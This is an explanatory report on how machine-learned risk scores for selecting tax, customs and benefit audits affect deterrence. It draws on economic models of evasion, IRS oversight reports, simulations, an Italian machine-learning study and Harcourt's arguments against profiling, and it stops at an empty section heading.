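# How Machine-Learned Audit Selection Affects Deterrence in Tax, Customs and Benefit Enforcement

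## How audits are selected and how they are meant to deter

Tax authorities, customs services and welfare agencies rely on what people report, such as their income, the value of a shipment or the number of people in their household. Officials have time to check only a small share of these reports. They used to choose which ones by experience and simple rules. Increasingly, a statistical model trained on past cases ranks all the reports first, and agencies usually tune it to find as many errors or as much money as possible. But agencies also use audits to discourage future cheating, both by the people they audit and by the large majority whom officials will never contact. They therefore also need to know whether cheating falls when a model finds more cheats per audit.

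An audit is any official check of a tax return, customs declaration or benefit claim, from a letter asking for documents to a visit. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) conducted around 85 percent of its audits of individuals by mail in 2023. A mail audit costs $564 on average, and a face-to-face audit costs $6,418. The paper also cites a survey in which most people who had been through a mail audit said they had not been audited, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which audits work by making an impression on people.

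A risk score is a model's numerical prediction of how likely a case is to contain an error, or how large the error is. Risk-based audits select cases using such a score, a rule or an official's suspicion, while random audits select cases by lot. The hit rate is the share of audits that lead to an adjustment, or correction, of the tax, duty or benefit. A false positive is a compliant person whom the model flags as suspicious.

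A hypothetical town has 1,000 taxpayers, 100 of whom cheat, and its tax office has enough staff for 20 audits. If the office picks names at random, it will on average catch two cheats, a hit rate of 10 percent. If a model raises the hit rate to 50 percent, the office catches ten cheats and audits ten honest people instead of eighteen. The same 20 audits now give a cheat a 10 percent chance of being audited, up from 2 percent, though 90 cheats still go uncaught.

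Economists distinguish two kinds of deterrence. Specific deterrence is the change in later compliance among people the agency audited. General deterrence is the change among people it could have audited but did not. The hit rate measures neither effect, and both are ignored in accuracy-tuned selection, which means choosing cases by risk score to find the most errors or money per audit.

The IRS's stated primary objective in selecting returns is to promote the highest degree of voluntary compliance, according to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the agency's watchdog. But the IRS judges its selection by the no-change rate, the share of audits that end without an adjustment, which is one minus the hit rate.

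### Evasion as a gamble

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published the standard economic model of tax evasion in 1972, adapting it from the theory of investment. In *An Evasive Topic*, a later survey of the field, Sandmo likens reported income to a safe asset, because the tax on it is certain, and unreported income to a risky one.

In its simplest form the model concerns a person who cares only about expected money and who considers evading one dollar of tax. With probability p an audit uncovers the evasion, and the person pays the dollar after all plus a fine f. Otherwise the person keeps the dollar. Compared with honest reporting, the gamble brings a gain of 1 with probability 1 − p and a loss of f with probability p, so the expected gain is

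(1 − p) − pf = 1 − p(1 + f).

The expected gain from evasion is positive whenever p is below 1/(1 + f). If the fine is half the evaded tax, f = 0.5 and the threshold is 1/1.5, so anyone with less than a 67 percent chance of being caught gains on average by evading. If the chance is 0.3 percent and the evaded tax is $1,000, the expected gain is $997 minus $1.50, or $995.50. The fine would have to exceed 330 times the tax to make evasion a loss on average.

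Allingham and Sandmo's full version allows for people who dislike risk. A person with true income W faces a tax rate t, hides an amount e, and if caught pays a penalty rate θ on that amount. Income after tax is Y = (1 − t)W + te if the evasion succeeds and Z = (1 − t)W − (θ − t)e if it fails. The person chooses e to maximise expected utility, (1 − p)U(Y) + pU(Z), and hides some income whenever t > pθ. This condition is the same as the threshold above when θ = (1 + f)t.

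Sandmo points out that this condition does not depend on risk aversion. When someone hides the first dollar, their income is almost the same whether or not they are caught, so an extra dollar is worth the same to them in both cases and the choice depends only on the expected gain. A more risk-averse person will still hide less overall. Raising p or θ reduces the amount hidden, and these are the only variables in the model that an enforcement agency can change.

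### Why most people pay anyway

Real audit rates are far below two thirds. The IRS audited 0.3 percent of individual returns for tax year 2021, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Who Gets Audited By The IRS?* If the model were literally true, nearly everyone would cheat at that rate. Yet by the IRS estimate that Beer and colleagues cite, individuals correctly reported about five sixths of the tax they owed between 2014 and 2016. The underreported 16.7 percent came to $278 billion a year.

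Much of the gap comes from treating the audit rate as the chance of discovery. In most Western countries employers report wages directly to the tax authority, so Sandmo observes that a worker who understates a salary is virtually certain to be found out. For that income, p is close to 1 even without an audit. Banks and listed companies likewise report much interest and dividend income. The probability is low for income that no third party reports, such as a small business's cash takings, and audits matter most there.

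People also act on the audit probability they believe in, and Sandmo mentions data suggesting that they put it well above the true one. A better machine-learned model immediately changes cheats' actual chance of being audited, but if nobody notices, beliefs stay the same and general deterrence does not change. Under a risk score, a person's chance of an audit also depends on what they write on the return, whereas the basic model holds this probability, p, fixed.

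Sandmo adds a term B(e) for the discomfort of cheating, and the condition for evading becomes t > pθ + B′(0)/U′(W(1 − t)). The extra term works as a "conscience tax", because a person starts evading only if the expected gain outweighs the guilt. Social stigma on discovery, which the 1972 paper already considered, has a similar effect. Both help explain why many people never begin to evade, but those who do evade still hide less when the chance of detection, p, rises.

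### What an audit can change

The basic model implies, strangely, that audits should have no specific deterrent effect. As Beer and colleagues explain, it takes income, tax rates, penalties and the audit rate as fixed and known. An audited taxpayer pays the bill, learns nothing new, and faces the same gamble the next year. The model can predict a change in later behaviour only if something is added to it, and the possible additions imply effects in different directions.

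An audit can change what a taxpayer believes about enforcement. Someone who is audited may conclude that the agency is watching and report more. But if the auditor overlooks hidden income, the taxpayer learns that it was well hidden and may report less. Laboratory experiments have also found a "bomb-crater effect", named after the idea that bombs never fall twice in the same crater, in which people cheat more straight after an audit because they think a second one in a row is very unlikely. Beer and colleagues describe this belief as a mistake, which it is when audits are independent random draws. Outside the laboratory, it depends on the selection rule. The belief is correct if the agency leaves recently audited people alone for a few years, but badly wrong if the agency adds past adjustments to the risk score.

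Audits also teach people the rules. Many taxpayers are unsure what they owe, and an audit that clarifies it can raise the tax they later report, or lower it if they had been overpaying to be safe. People who resent an audit as unfair may lose the willingness to pay that B(e) represents, and some try to recover what the audit cost them through new evasion. Auditing a false positive is least likely to improve compliance, because an honest person has little or no evasion to give up.

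Beer and colleagues point out that theory alone does not settle which of these forces is stronger, because its predictions depend on the assumptions. Researchers are therefore interested in field evidence, such as the Norwegian and Danish studies that follow audited taxpayers into later years.

### From past cases to a list of names

A selection system starts with training data. In supervised learning, these are past cases labeled with their known outcomes, such as a $4,000 error or no error. In unsupervised learning, the cases have no labels, and the algorithm looks for patterns in them. The designers then choose a prediction target, such as the probability of any error or the expected size of the adjustment. This choice affects audit results. TIGTA reports that when the IRS piloted a new selection model for individual returns, the model brought in more tax per hour of audit work but also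 led to more audits that changed nothing.

Next, the model scores every new case. An IRS model that identifies issues on individual returns does this line by line. It predicts each line's amount from the rest of the return and compares the prediction with the amount the taxpayer entered. The bigger the difference, the higher the risk score for that line.

The agency then ranks the cases and works down the list until it runs out of staff, so the cutoff depends on how many cases its staff can handle. A score above the cutoff does not mean that the case has met a standard of proof. If the agency loses a third of its auditors, the cutoff rises, and some people who would have been audited last year are not audited this year, even though nothing in their returns has changed. The share of cases selected can be small. For tax year 2021, the IRS counted 1,617 potential large partnerships. It sent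 150 returns to human reviewers and, as of April 2024, had selected 82 for audit, nearly all of them from those 150.

In most of the IRS's compliance uses of AI, the system supplies a risk score or a recommendation and an official decides whether to act on it, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the IRS by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. GAO found two exceptions, both in fraud detection. One of them automatically pauses a refund when a return looks like identity theft, and an employee reviews it afterwards. Reviewers' independence varies. The model for individual returns gives the auditor its three top-scoring issues, and the auditor may drop them or add others. With a model for mid-sized corporations, the IRS withholds the scores from reviewers, so they at least cannot defer to the scores.

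Finally, audit outcomes should go back into the training data, but TIGTA found that the IRS's newer models learn from current returns and do not always take in audit results. Timing is part of the reason. For tax year 2021, the first audits could start in October 2022, and the model for individual returns made its last run in February 2023, when most audits were still open. Corporate audits that closed in fiscal year 2023 had taken more than a year on average. TIGTA recommended using the results anyway, for example to stop the model from recommending issues that repeatedly prove unproductive, and the IRS agreed, subject to staffing.

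### The selective labels problem

An agency finds out whether a case contained an error only if it audits that case. The labels used to train a model therefore come only from cases chosen by earlier selection, and the model's predictions reflect those choices. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. Neither better feedback nor more data from ordinary audits would remove it.

Suppose a tax office has for years audited many restaurants and very few online sellers. Its files hold 2,000 restaurant audits, 800 of which led to adjustments, and 15 audits of online sellers. A model trained on these files will score many restaurants high, with good reason, but will have very little data on the sellers. So the office audits more restaurants, gets similar results, and keeps a respectable hit rate of 40 percent. Online sellers may be cheating twice as much, but the office's statistics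 would not show it, because the hit rate covers only audited cases.

The problem can arise even for types of case that the agency audits often. Experienced officials act on information that never reaches the database, such as a tip from a former employee. If officials choose restaurants to audit this way, those restaurants will be less compliant than others with identical returns, and a model that uses only the returns to predict audit results will overstate the risk of the restaurants that were not audited.

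Random audits are the standard remedy because they produce labels for every kind of taxpayer in proportion. The IRS conducts them through its National Research Program, which gives it a statistically valid picture of compliance. But most random audits examine people who have done little wrong, and each takes staff away from a likelier case. An agency that judges itself by its hit rate will therefore be tempted to cut random audits.

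Unsupervised models need no labels, but they detect unusual returns, which are not necessarily wrong. A family with an enormous hospital bill files an unusual but honest return. If most businesses in a trade leave out a fifth of their cash takings, the evasion is already part of the expected figure and does not show up as an anomaly. Testing whether high anomaly scores identify evasion still requires audits, and therefore labels. The IRS told TIGTA that it was reviewing a sample of partnership returns in which its model had found no risk, a sensible check that ordinary selection would never provide.

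### From secret formulas to machine learning

In 1969, long before the current interest in AI, the IRS introduced its DIF score, a statistical formula that ranks returns by their audit potential. The agency estimates the formula from research audits and keeps it secret because a taxpayer who knew the weights could prepare a return that scored below the cutoff. IRS managers do not class DIF as AI, though TIGTA describes it as a supervised learning model, as are many systems now called AI. DIF is still in use, and about 29 percent of the field audits that the small-business division closed in fiscal year 2023 began with a DIF score. The IRS also uses simpler flags, such as the Dependent Database, which is covered in GAO's *Tax Enforcement* and applies rules to check returns that claim refundable credits against other government records.

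For a long time, employees known as classifiers read the high-scoring returns and decided what, if anything, to audit. When the IRS gave the same pool of returns to different classifiers, they reached different results. In 2017 it began building the line-by-line model to replace them, and tested it against manual classification in a controlled pilot. Automating the job freed 14 classifiers to conduct audits, which the agency estimated could add about $26 million a year in assessments. The corporate model followed in March 2021, after tests on past audit results but without a randomised trial. A model for large partnerships came later, without a pilot.

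TIGTA found that the IRS had no adequate process for checking whether these models, once in use, performed better than the methods they replaced. The IRS could not readily show that the models were improving its audits overall. Showing that they change how people report would require further evidence.

The number of systems has still grown quickly. GAO counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025, compared with the 10 the agency had reported in August 2022. Some of that growth reflects late reporting, since 43 of the uses began before August 2022 but entered the inventory later. But the IRS started 84 of the 126 between June 2022 and June 2025, so most of the increase is real. Tax compliance and fraud detection accounted for 43 uses, of which 18 were in operation. The IRS had marked 65 of the 126 as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research, so the public cannot see the full inventory.

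The number of staff who run these systems and act on what they flag fell over the same period. The IRS research and analytics unit told GAO that it lost 63 employees who worked on AI full or part time, about a tenth of the unit's workforce, between January and May 2025. Audit and collection staff fell from 27,217 in fiscal year 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to CFO Brew, which used TIGTA figures. New audits of individual returns fell by 30 percent between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and audit revenue fell from $10.0 billion to $6.5 billion. One official told GAO that the agency might not deploy a model for prioritising audits because there might be nobody left to carry them out.

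Fewer audits also produce fewer audit results for training models. IRS officials warned GAO that the agency may not have enough of this data to train new models reliably, or to retrain old ones when a change in tax law changes how people comply. Random audits would be the most useful source, but they are hard to defend when staff are short.

The data that go into the models also receive little oversight. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that in September 2026 TIGTA examined the records for five high-impact AI uses at the IRS and found testing documentation for only one. IRS managers said they had checked the data but had not prioritised documenting the checks. The agency agreed to standardise the checks and to complete impact assessments for the high-impact uses deployed as of November 2026.

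## The view that accurate selection deters more

Many tax administrations and public finance economists expect a more accurate model to deter more cheating with the same number of audits. In the hypothetical town, the model raised the chance of an audit for cheats and lowered it for honest people from 2 to about 1.1 percent. The lower chance for honest people also helps deter cheating, because an audit takes time and causes worry even for someone honest. People run that risk under random selection whether they cheat or not, but under accurate selection they can avoid much of it by being honest.

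The argument is stronger when applied to how much people cheat. If a model predicts the size of errors well, someone who hides €10,000 gets a higher risk score than someone who hides €1,000, and so is more likely to be audited. Hiding one more euro therefore raises the chance of an audit that could uncover everything already hidden.

### The slope of the audit schedule

Let e be the tax a person evades, in euros, and a(e) the chance of an audit for someone who evades that much. Keep the simplest model of evasion, with its fine f per evaded euro, and assume that an audit finds everything. The expected gain from evasion is

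G(e) = e − a(e)(1 + f)e,

and its slope, which is the gain from one more euro of evasion, is

G′(e) = 1 − (1 + f)(a(e) + e·a′(e)).

In the last bracket, a(e) is the chance of losing the extra euro, and e·a′(e) is the added risk to everything the person was already hiding. Random audits deter only through the level of the audit rate, because a′(e) is zero, while accurate selection also deters through how steeply the audit rate rises with the amount hidden.

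Suppose the fine is half the evaded tax, f = 0.5. A flat audit rate of 2 percent leaves an expected gain of 97 cents per euro evaded, whatever the total. If the rate instead starts at zero and rises by 4 percentage points for every €1,000 evaded, the slope of the expected gain becomes 1 − 0.00012e, which reaches zero at about €8,300. Beyond that point, each further euro evaded reduces the person's expected gain.

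| Tax evaded | Audit rate on the rising schedule | Expected gain, flat 2% rate | Expected gain, rising schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2,000 | 8% | €1,940 | €1,760 |
| €5,000 | 20% | €4,850 | €3,500 |
| €8,333 | 33% | €8,083 | €4,167 |
| €12,000 | 48% | €11,640 | €3,360 |
| €16,667 | 67% | €16,167 | €0 |

At the turning point the audit rate is 33 percent. A flat rate of 33 percent would stop nobody, because each hidden euro would still gain the evader 50 cents on average. The slope of the schedule cancels that gain. The schedule limits evasion but does not end it, because a person who stops at the turning point still expects to gain more than €4,000.

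### Why a fixed number of audits cannot hold the schedule

An office might have staff for 20 audits and face 1,000 people who can all evade this much. If everyone moves to the turning point, the schedule requires 333 audits, but the office can do only 20. The actual audit rate is then 2 percent, and people again gain by hiding more.

A steeper schedule does not reduce the number of audits needed. If the audit rate rises in a straight line from zero, people stop hiding more income when the rate reaches 33 percent, whatever the slope. Doubling the slope halves the amount each person hides, to about €4,200, but the office must still audit a third of them. It can keep to the schedule only if few people are able to evade. If employers and banks report all the income of 940 of the 1,000 people, the other 60 require 20 audits, provided that the model selects none of the 940.

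In practice, agencies work down a ranked list, so a person's chance of an audit depends on how much they hide compared with others. Suppose the average rate stays at 2 percent, and a person's own rate rises by 4 percentage points for every €1,000 they hide above the average of the others. The office then never needs more than 20 audits, and hiding more still raises a person's chance of an audit. By the formula above, everyone hides about €16,200. This is an improvement on the flat rate, which sets no limit, but it is nearly twice the amount hidden under the schedule that required more audits than the office could do. Everyone also keeps an average of 97 cents of each hidden euro.

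*A competitive audit selection mechanism with incomplete information* (2025) reports a laboratory test of rules like this one with 200 participants, mostly students, in the Czech city of Brno. Participants heard the rules, received a random income each round and chose how much of it to declare at a tax rate of 60 percent. Audited participants lost all the income they had not declared. The test compared three rules, each with an expected audit rate of 40 percent. One selected participants at random. Under another, a participant's chance of an audit rose the less they declared compared with the four others in their group. Under the third, it rose the more they hid compared with the others, as if the authority had a rough estimate of each person's true income.

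Participants declared more when audits depended on declared income than when they were random, and most when audits depended on hidden income. The number of audits was the same, so the slope changed behaviour. But ranking people by declared income sent more audits to the poor, and the gain in revenue was small and statistically insignificant. Revenue rose clearly only when the rule used information about true income. The experiment selected people with a fixed formula rather than a learned model, and its 40 percent audit rate is far above any ordinary tax audit rate.

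Paradisi and Sartori (2024), in *Using Prediction Models to Design Tax Enforcement*, make the strongest theoretical case for this view. In their model, the tax authority predicts each person's true income, and taxpayers know that it uses these predictions to choose whom to audit. If the predictions are precise enough, the authority can collect almost all the tax due, but very little of it comes from the audits themselves, because the best use of the predictions is to make people declare more in the first place. In simulations calibrated to administrative audit data, plausible improvements in precision raised revenue only modestly, but achieving the same gain without a prediction model would have required a large increase in the audit budget. An agency that followed this theory would expect a good model to find less evasion over time, and so would not treat a falling hit rate as a sign of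 failure.

The result depends on how taxpayers can respond. In *Catch Laffer If You Can*, Distefano and Reito (2025) analyse a game of concealment and detection between a taxpayer and a tax agency. They find that when the government maximises expected net revenue, more efficient audits do not change that revenue.

### Simulated taxpayers who have to guess

Real taxpayers do not know the audit rule and have to guess their chances of being audited. Hashimzade, Myles and Rablen (2016), in *Predictive analytics and the targeting of audits*, simulated taxpayers who do the same. In every period, each taxpayer chooses between a job, where evasion is impossible because employers report wages, and two kinds of self-employment, one riskier than the other. Those who tolerate risk tend to choose self-employment, so the people most willing to evade gather where evasion is possible.

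After an audit, a taxpayer's estimate of the chance of another jumps to a fixed level, then shrinks in each period without an audit. When two taxpayers in the same occupation meet and exchange information, each moves their estimate a quarter of the way towards the other's. Taxpayers also get some satisfaction from paying in full, and this counts for more as the number of honest people they have met rises. When 5 percent of the self-employed were audited at random, these taxpayers came to believe that the rate was between 17 and 19 percent. Compliance settled at around 89 percent in the safer kind of self-employment and 83 percent in the riskier one.

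After 100 periods, the simulated authority switches to risk scores. It fits a regression to past audit results, using declared income, occupation and whether the person was audited in the previous period. It then audits the 5 percent of taxpayers with the highest predicted evasion and refits the regression each period with the new results. The model is very simple by current standards, but it learns from past cases in the same way as current models. Hashimzade and colleagues compared this fully targeted approach with random audits and with mixtures in which 25, 50 or 75 percent of audits were targeted.

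Revenue rose with the share of targeted audits and was highest when the authority targeted all of them. Full targeting also increased compliance in both kinds of self-employment. The regression directed audits towards the riskier kind, so people in the safer kind thought an audit less likely, but they still complied more. Hashimzade and colleagues attribute the increase to the honesty norm, which grew stronger as people met more compliant taxpayers.

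The simulated gain probably arises because targeted audits reach evaders instead of honest people. The audited evaders expect another audit and report more for a while, which influences the people they meet. This differs from the mechanism in the audit schedule. Each simulated taxpayer has one estimate of the audit rate for each occupation and expects it to be the same however much they hide, so e·a′(e) does not affect their decisions.

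Partial targeting worked less well. When the authority targeted only a quarter of its audits, revenue still rose, but the norm did not strengthen, and compliance in the safer kind of self-employment fell below its level under random audits. Hashimzade and colleagues also tried ranking people by their probability of evading instead of the predicted amount. Revenue was about the same. But in a run where half the audits were random, the targeted audits moved from one occupation to the other after about 100 periods, and compliance fell in the occupation they had left.

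Hashimzade and Myles (2017), in *Risk-based Audits in a Behavioral Model*, repeated the exercise with an audit rate of 10 percent and taxpayers who grow more cautious with age. Targeting raised revenue by about 7 percent at a typical point in the distribution, and revenue in the worst period under targeting was higher than in the best period under random audits. The self-employed declared a larger share of their income, and the gap between the two occupations narrowed. The regression in effect produced a cutoff, with the authority auditing almost everyone in the lowest three percentiles of declared income and few people much above them. The pattern persisted at audit rates of 5 percent and 1 percent. The simulated taxpayers never work out that there is a cutoff, but a real taxpayer who did could declare just enough to clear it and hide the rest.

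Several other assumptions favour targeting. Audits in both simulations uncover all hidden income. Real audits miss some of it, which may be why the simulated regression predicts more evasion at low declared incomes, while Feinstein's earlier study of IRS data found the opposite. Nobody in the simulations resents an audit or learns from it that the auditor overlooked something. In the main results, people also expect one audit to lead to another, the reverse of the bomb-crater effect that Beer and colleagues describe. Hashimzade and colleagues also ran their model with the bomb-crater effect and found a similar pattern in revenue. But they chose the parameters rather than estimating them from tax records, so the simulations show that targeting can raise compliance but do not measure by how much. Norwegian researchers have studied how people with different risk scores report after an audit.

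### How much more evasion a model finds

The view also requires models to find more evasion than officials do. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues tested this in *Refining public policies with machine learning* (2025), using about 19 million tax returns from Italian sole proprietors for 2007 to 2012 and 257,701 audits. The Italian Revenue Agency audits about 2 percent of such returns. The researchers trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 80 percent of the audited taxpayers and tested it on the rest. It used about 250 variables, including income, costs, sector and location.

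Battaglini and colleagues had no random audits to overcome the selective labels problem. But the agency has five years to audit a return, and it audits some returns only in the fourth or fifth year. Inspectors could have chosen these returns earlier using the same information, and the audit results are known. The researchers therefore took the audits from the first three years, removed the 10 percent with the lowest predicted evasion, and replaced them with late audits from the same local office, choosing those with the highest predicted evasion.

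Dropping the least promising 10 percent of audits lost only 3.1 percent of the evasion detected. Replacing them with audits chosen by machine learning raised detected evasion by 39 percent (38 percent in an earlier draft), or €175 million a year. The amount of evaded tax that people paid back rose by 29 percent, or €28 million. The gap is large because many people with big assessments appeal or do not pay. A linear regression raised detected evasion by 31 percent in the same exercise, so much of the improvement did not need machine learning.

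The late audits substitute for missing labels, but they are not a random sample of the returns nobody checked, because inspectors chose them too, perhaps for reasons that do not appear in the data. Battaglini and colleagues found that early and late audits with the same predicted evasion had similar results. This makes selection less of a worry for audited returns, but it cannot show whether the predictions hold for returns that were never audited. When they let the model choose from all returns and used its predictions for those never audited, the gain was 83 percent, a figure they call speculative. The 39 percent gain is also not new money over the full five years, because the agency eventually audited the replacement returns. It would gain that much only if it could find equally good cases to fill the later audit slots.

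The random forest also explained 13 percent of the variation in detected evasion between individual returns. It predicted averages well enough to improve a ranking, but many large evaders still receive modest scores. An Italian business owner's chance of being audited therefore rises with evasion much less steeply than it would if selection tracked true evasion.

Some of the gain came from moving audits between groups, and the gain fell to 18 percent when replacements had to come from the same income bracket or sector. Battaglini and colleagues note that moving audits could weaken deterrence in the groups that lose them, a concern related to the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt's objection to profiling.

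All these figures measure detection, because the returns were already filed and nobody in the study could respond to the new rule. Battaglini and colleagues argue that any response would add to the benefit, because evaders who knew they were more likely to be audited would evade less. But they also defend their estimates by arguing that taxpayers cannot see the selection rule and would take a long time to learn it. Until they learn it, better selection cannot add to general deterrence. Even among people who are audited, the audits that recover the most money may not be the ones that most improve later compliance. Lacoste and Farooq's *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* (2026) found that, in Pakistan, choosing audits for the money they recover immediately did worse than choosing them for their long-run deterrent effect.

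## The view that accurate selection can increase evasion

An agency with a fixed number of staff can audit one group more only by auditing another less. Bernard Harcourt based an objection to statistical targeting on this constraint in *Against Prediction* (2007), a book about policing, sentencing and parole. When audits move to a group with a high rate of evasion, that group evades less, but the group that loses audits has less to fear and evades more. Whether total evasion rises or falls depends on each group's responsiveness, meaning how far its evasion falls when its audit rate rises, and not on which group evades more to begin with.

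Most of Harcourt's examples come from criminal justice, especially highway searches for drugs. But in *A Reader's Companion to Against Prediction* (2007), a reply to three reviewers, he lists the IRS's algorithms for detecting tax evaders alongside parole scores and racial profiling.

### Two groups and 200 audits

Suppose a tax agency can audit 200 people across two groups, H and L, with 1,000 taxpayers each. Auditors pick people at random within each group and always detect evasion. At first they audit 10 percent of each group. In group H 30 percent of people evade, and in group L 20 percent do, so the audits catch 50 of the 500 evaders.

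An audit in H is more likely to find something, so the agency moves 50 audits there from L, which makes the audit rates 15 percent in H and 5 percent in L. If each extra percentage point of audits cuts evasion by 0.5 points in H and 1.5 points in L, evasion falls by 2.5 points in H and rises by 7.5 points in L, leaving both groups at 27.5 percent. The agency catches 55 evaders, up from 50, but the number of evaders has risen from 500 to 550.

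If H is instead the more responsive group, with the two figures swapped, the same move brings the evasion rate in both groups to 22.5 percent. Evaders fall to 450 and hits fall to 45, so an agency that judges the policy by hits would conclude that it had failed, even though it reduced evasion.

| More responsive group | Audit rates (H, L) | Evasion rates (H, L) | Evaders | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
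| Either | 10%, 10% | 30%, 20% | 500 | 50 |
| L | 15%, 5% | 27.5%, 27.5% | 550 | 55 |
| L | 20%, 0% | 25%, 35% | 600 | 50 |
| L | 0%, 20% | 35%, 5% | 400 | 10 |
| H | 15%, 5% | 22.5%, 22.5% | 450 | 45 |
| H | 20%, 0% | 15%, 25% | 400 | 30 |

When L is more responsive, the agency does best by putting every audit in L. It then catches only 10 people, a hit rate of 5 percent, because the audits have nearly ended evasion in that group. In this version, both groups would evade at 35 percent without audits. H looks riskier at an audit rate of 10 percent only because audits deter its members less, so a model trained on these results would send audits to the people they deter least.

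Each audit moved from L to H changes the number of evaders by L's responsiveness minus H's, which here is 1.5 − 0.5, or one more evader. Group size does not matter, because taking an audit from a larger group lowers each person's risk by less but affects more people. If two groups respond equally per percentage point, moving a few searches between them therefore leaves total crime unchanged, whatever their sizes. Diggit Magazine's *The irrationality of ethnic profiling* is mistaken in arguing that profiling a minority raises total crime because the majority is so much larger.

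Economists usually measure responsiveness as an elasticity, the percentage fall in evasion for a 1 percent rise in the audit rate. A 1 percent fall in evasion removes three evaders from H and two from L. Starting from equal audit rates, moving audits to H therefore increases total evasion only if L's elasticity is more than one and a half times H's. Harcourt overstates the case when he writes, in a passage that the sociologist Peter Moskos quotes in a review, that profiling a group with the lower elasticity will probably increase total crime. In the first version of the example, L's elasticity is four and a half times H's.

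### Why equal hit rates do not minimise evasion

Harcourt was arguing against a model that the economists John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd published in 2001. In it, police search whichever group of drivers yields more hits, drivers in that group respond by carrying drugs less often, and the process stops when the hit rates are equal. A tax agency that behaved this way would stop at audit rates of 15 and 5 percent in both versions of the example, with 550 evaders in one and 450 in the other.

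Barnes (2008) points out in *Against Judgment* that the model accounts for responsiveness. The police in it fail to minimise crime because they aim instead to raise the success rate of their searches. Barnes suspects that police adopt this goal because hits are easy to measure and the effect of policing on the crime rate is not. Tax agencies face the same measurement problem.

Dominitz and Knowles (2005), in *Crime Minimization and Racial Bias*, use a mathematical model to explain why maximising hits differs from minimising offences. In the model, everyone has a threshold, the search rate at which an offence stops being worth the risk. Applied to tax, someone with a threshold of 12 percent evades when the audit rate is 10 percent but not when it is 15 percent. The hit rate includes everyone whose threshold is above the current audit rate, even people no realistic rate would deter. The deterrent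 effect of one more audit depends only on people whose thresholds are just above the current rate. To minimise offences, an agency moves audits between groups until that effect is the same in each, and hit rates can then differ in either direction. Dominitz and Knowles also cite Persico's finding that the search policy that maximises hits can even maximise crime.

A model trained on past audits estimates how many people in each group evade. The same data provide very little information about how many are close to their threshold, because each case is labeled only with what the auditor found.

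Harcourt defines his groups by traits that people cannot change by reporting honestly, and in the example everyone in H faces the same audit rate, honest or not. Real risk scores also use figures from the return, and to the extent that those figures track evasion, the argument for a rising audit schedule still holds. Harcourt's objection applies more strongly the more a score relies on someone's trade or region.

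### How little is known about responsiveness

Harcourt concedes that nobody has a good idea how the elasticities of different groups compare. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, whose review *Harcourt contra divinationem* endorses the argument, adds that advocates of profiling have not tried to find out. Without that comparison, advocates cannot justify profiling as a way to reduce crime, and Harcourt has shown only that profiling can increase crime, not that it does.

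One of the few comparisons comes from Israeli traffic enforcement. In December 1996 Israel raised the fine for running a red light from 400 to 1,000 shekels, and Avner Bar-Ilan and Bruce Sacerdote compared how groups of drivers responded. *Profiling for crime reduction under severely uncertain elasticities* (Davidovitch and Ben-Haim, 2008) uses their results. Young drivers and drivers with convictions for property crime both ran more red lights than average, but young drivers responded more strongly to the fine, while those with convictions responded about as much as everyone else. Non-Jewish drivers responded much less than average. These are responses to a larger fine, though Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote found that drivers responded similarly to cameras, which raise the chance of being caught.

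The usual advice to target the high-risk group is probably right for young drivers, who are both riskier and more responsive to enforcement than average. Drivers aged 17 to 30 made up 14.5 percent of the population, and Davidovitch and Ben-Haim's best estimate was that violations would be lowest if this group received 26.8 percent of enforcement. But even a small error in the estimated response could push violations above the predicted minimum. A planner content with a reduction of only 2 percent, from 0.050 to 0.049 violations per driver over three and a half years, would be safer giving the group 20 percent of enforcement.

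Some evidence also counts directly against Harcourt. Davidovitch and Ben-Haim cite a 2006 study by Paul Heaton in which crime rates rose after New Jersey adopted a policy against racial profiling.

Moskos doubts that offenders make such calculations. If police stop more Black drug couriers, a supplier will send more couriers, and a slightly lower risk is unlikely to draw more white people into the work. Tax evasion fits Harcourt's assumptions better because it is a financial decision that many people make alone and repeat every year.

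A group's responsiveness can also change once it is targeted. Diggit Magazine cites research on legitimacy, according to which people tend to obey the law only if they consider it legitimate. A group that feels singled out may become less responsive than when it was measured, which would make moving audits to that group less effective.

### The ratchet

Harcourt's second argument is that selective checking produces a growing gap between the people who commit offences and the people who appear in the records, which he calls the ratchet effect. In one of his examples, a city of a million people has a minority of 200,000. Offences are committed by 8 percent of the minority and 6 percent of the majority. If police search 10,000 people at random, they catch 640 offenders, a quarter of them from the minority, which matches the minority's share of all offenders. If police instead make 4,000 of the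 10,000 searches in the minority, they catch 680 offenders, 47 percent of them from the minority.

Suppose the police then divide the next 10,000 searches in line with these records and search the minority 47 percent of the time. They catch 694 people, 54 percent of them from the minority. In the round after that, they catch 708, 61 percent of them from the minority. Because hits keep rising, each round seems to justify the next, even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

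A tax agency would make this mistake if it audited each trade in proportion to its share of known evaders. A model that predicts the chance of an error per audit avoids it, because extra audits of a trade add clean results as well as errors. In the city, such a model would keep estimating 8 and 6 percent. The ratchet can return if the score counts past adjustments, because frequent audits give people more chances to receive one.

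Audit records can also hide a difference between groups. Harcourt distinguishes the "real" offending rate, which reflects the current pattern of searches, from the "natural" rate, which police would find if they searched at random. In the tax example, H and L both evade at 27.5 percent once H is audited three times as often as L. An analyst who saw only those results would conclude that the groups were equally compliant. The analyst would need random audits of both groups to learn that H evades more when both face the same audit rate.

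Harcourt's two arguments are hard to reconcile. The first requires people to respond to enforcement, but the ratchet requires them to respond very little. Otherwise, offending in the targeted group would fall and police would have less reason to keep adding searches. According to Barnes, Harcourt accepts in the reply to reviewers that the ratchet is inconsistent with rational behaviour. In that case, the ratchet depends on officials misreading their own data.

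Officials sometimes ignore their own data. In Missouri in 2001, police found contraband on 22 percent of the white drivers they searched, 15 percent of Black drivers and 11 percent of Hispanic drivers, according to figures that Dominitz and Knowles cite. Yet police generally appeared to search Black and Hispanic drivers more. That pattern does not maximise hits, and in the model by Knowles, Persico and Todd it is a sign of bias.

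### Margalioth's reply

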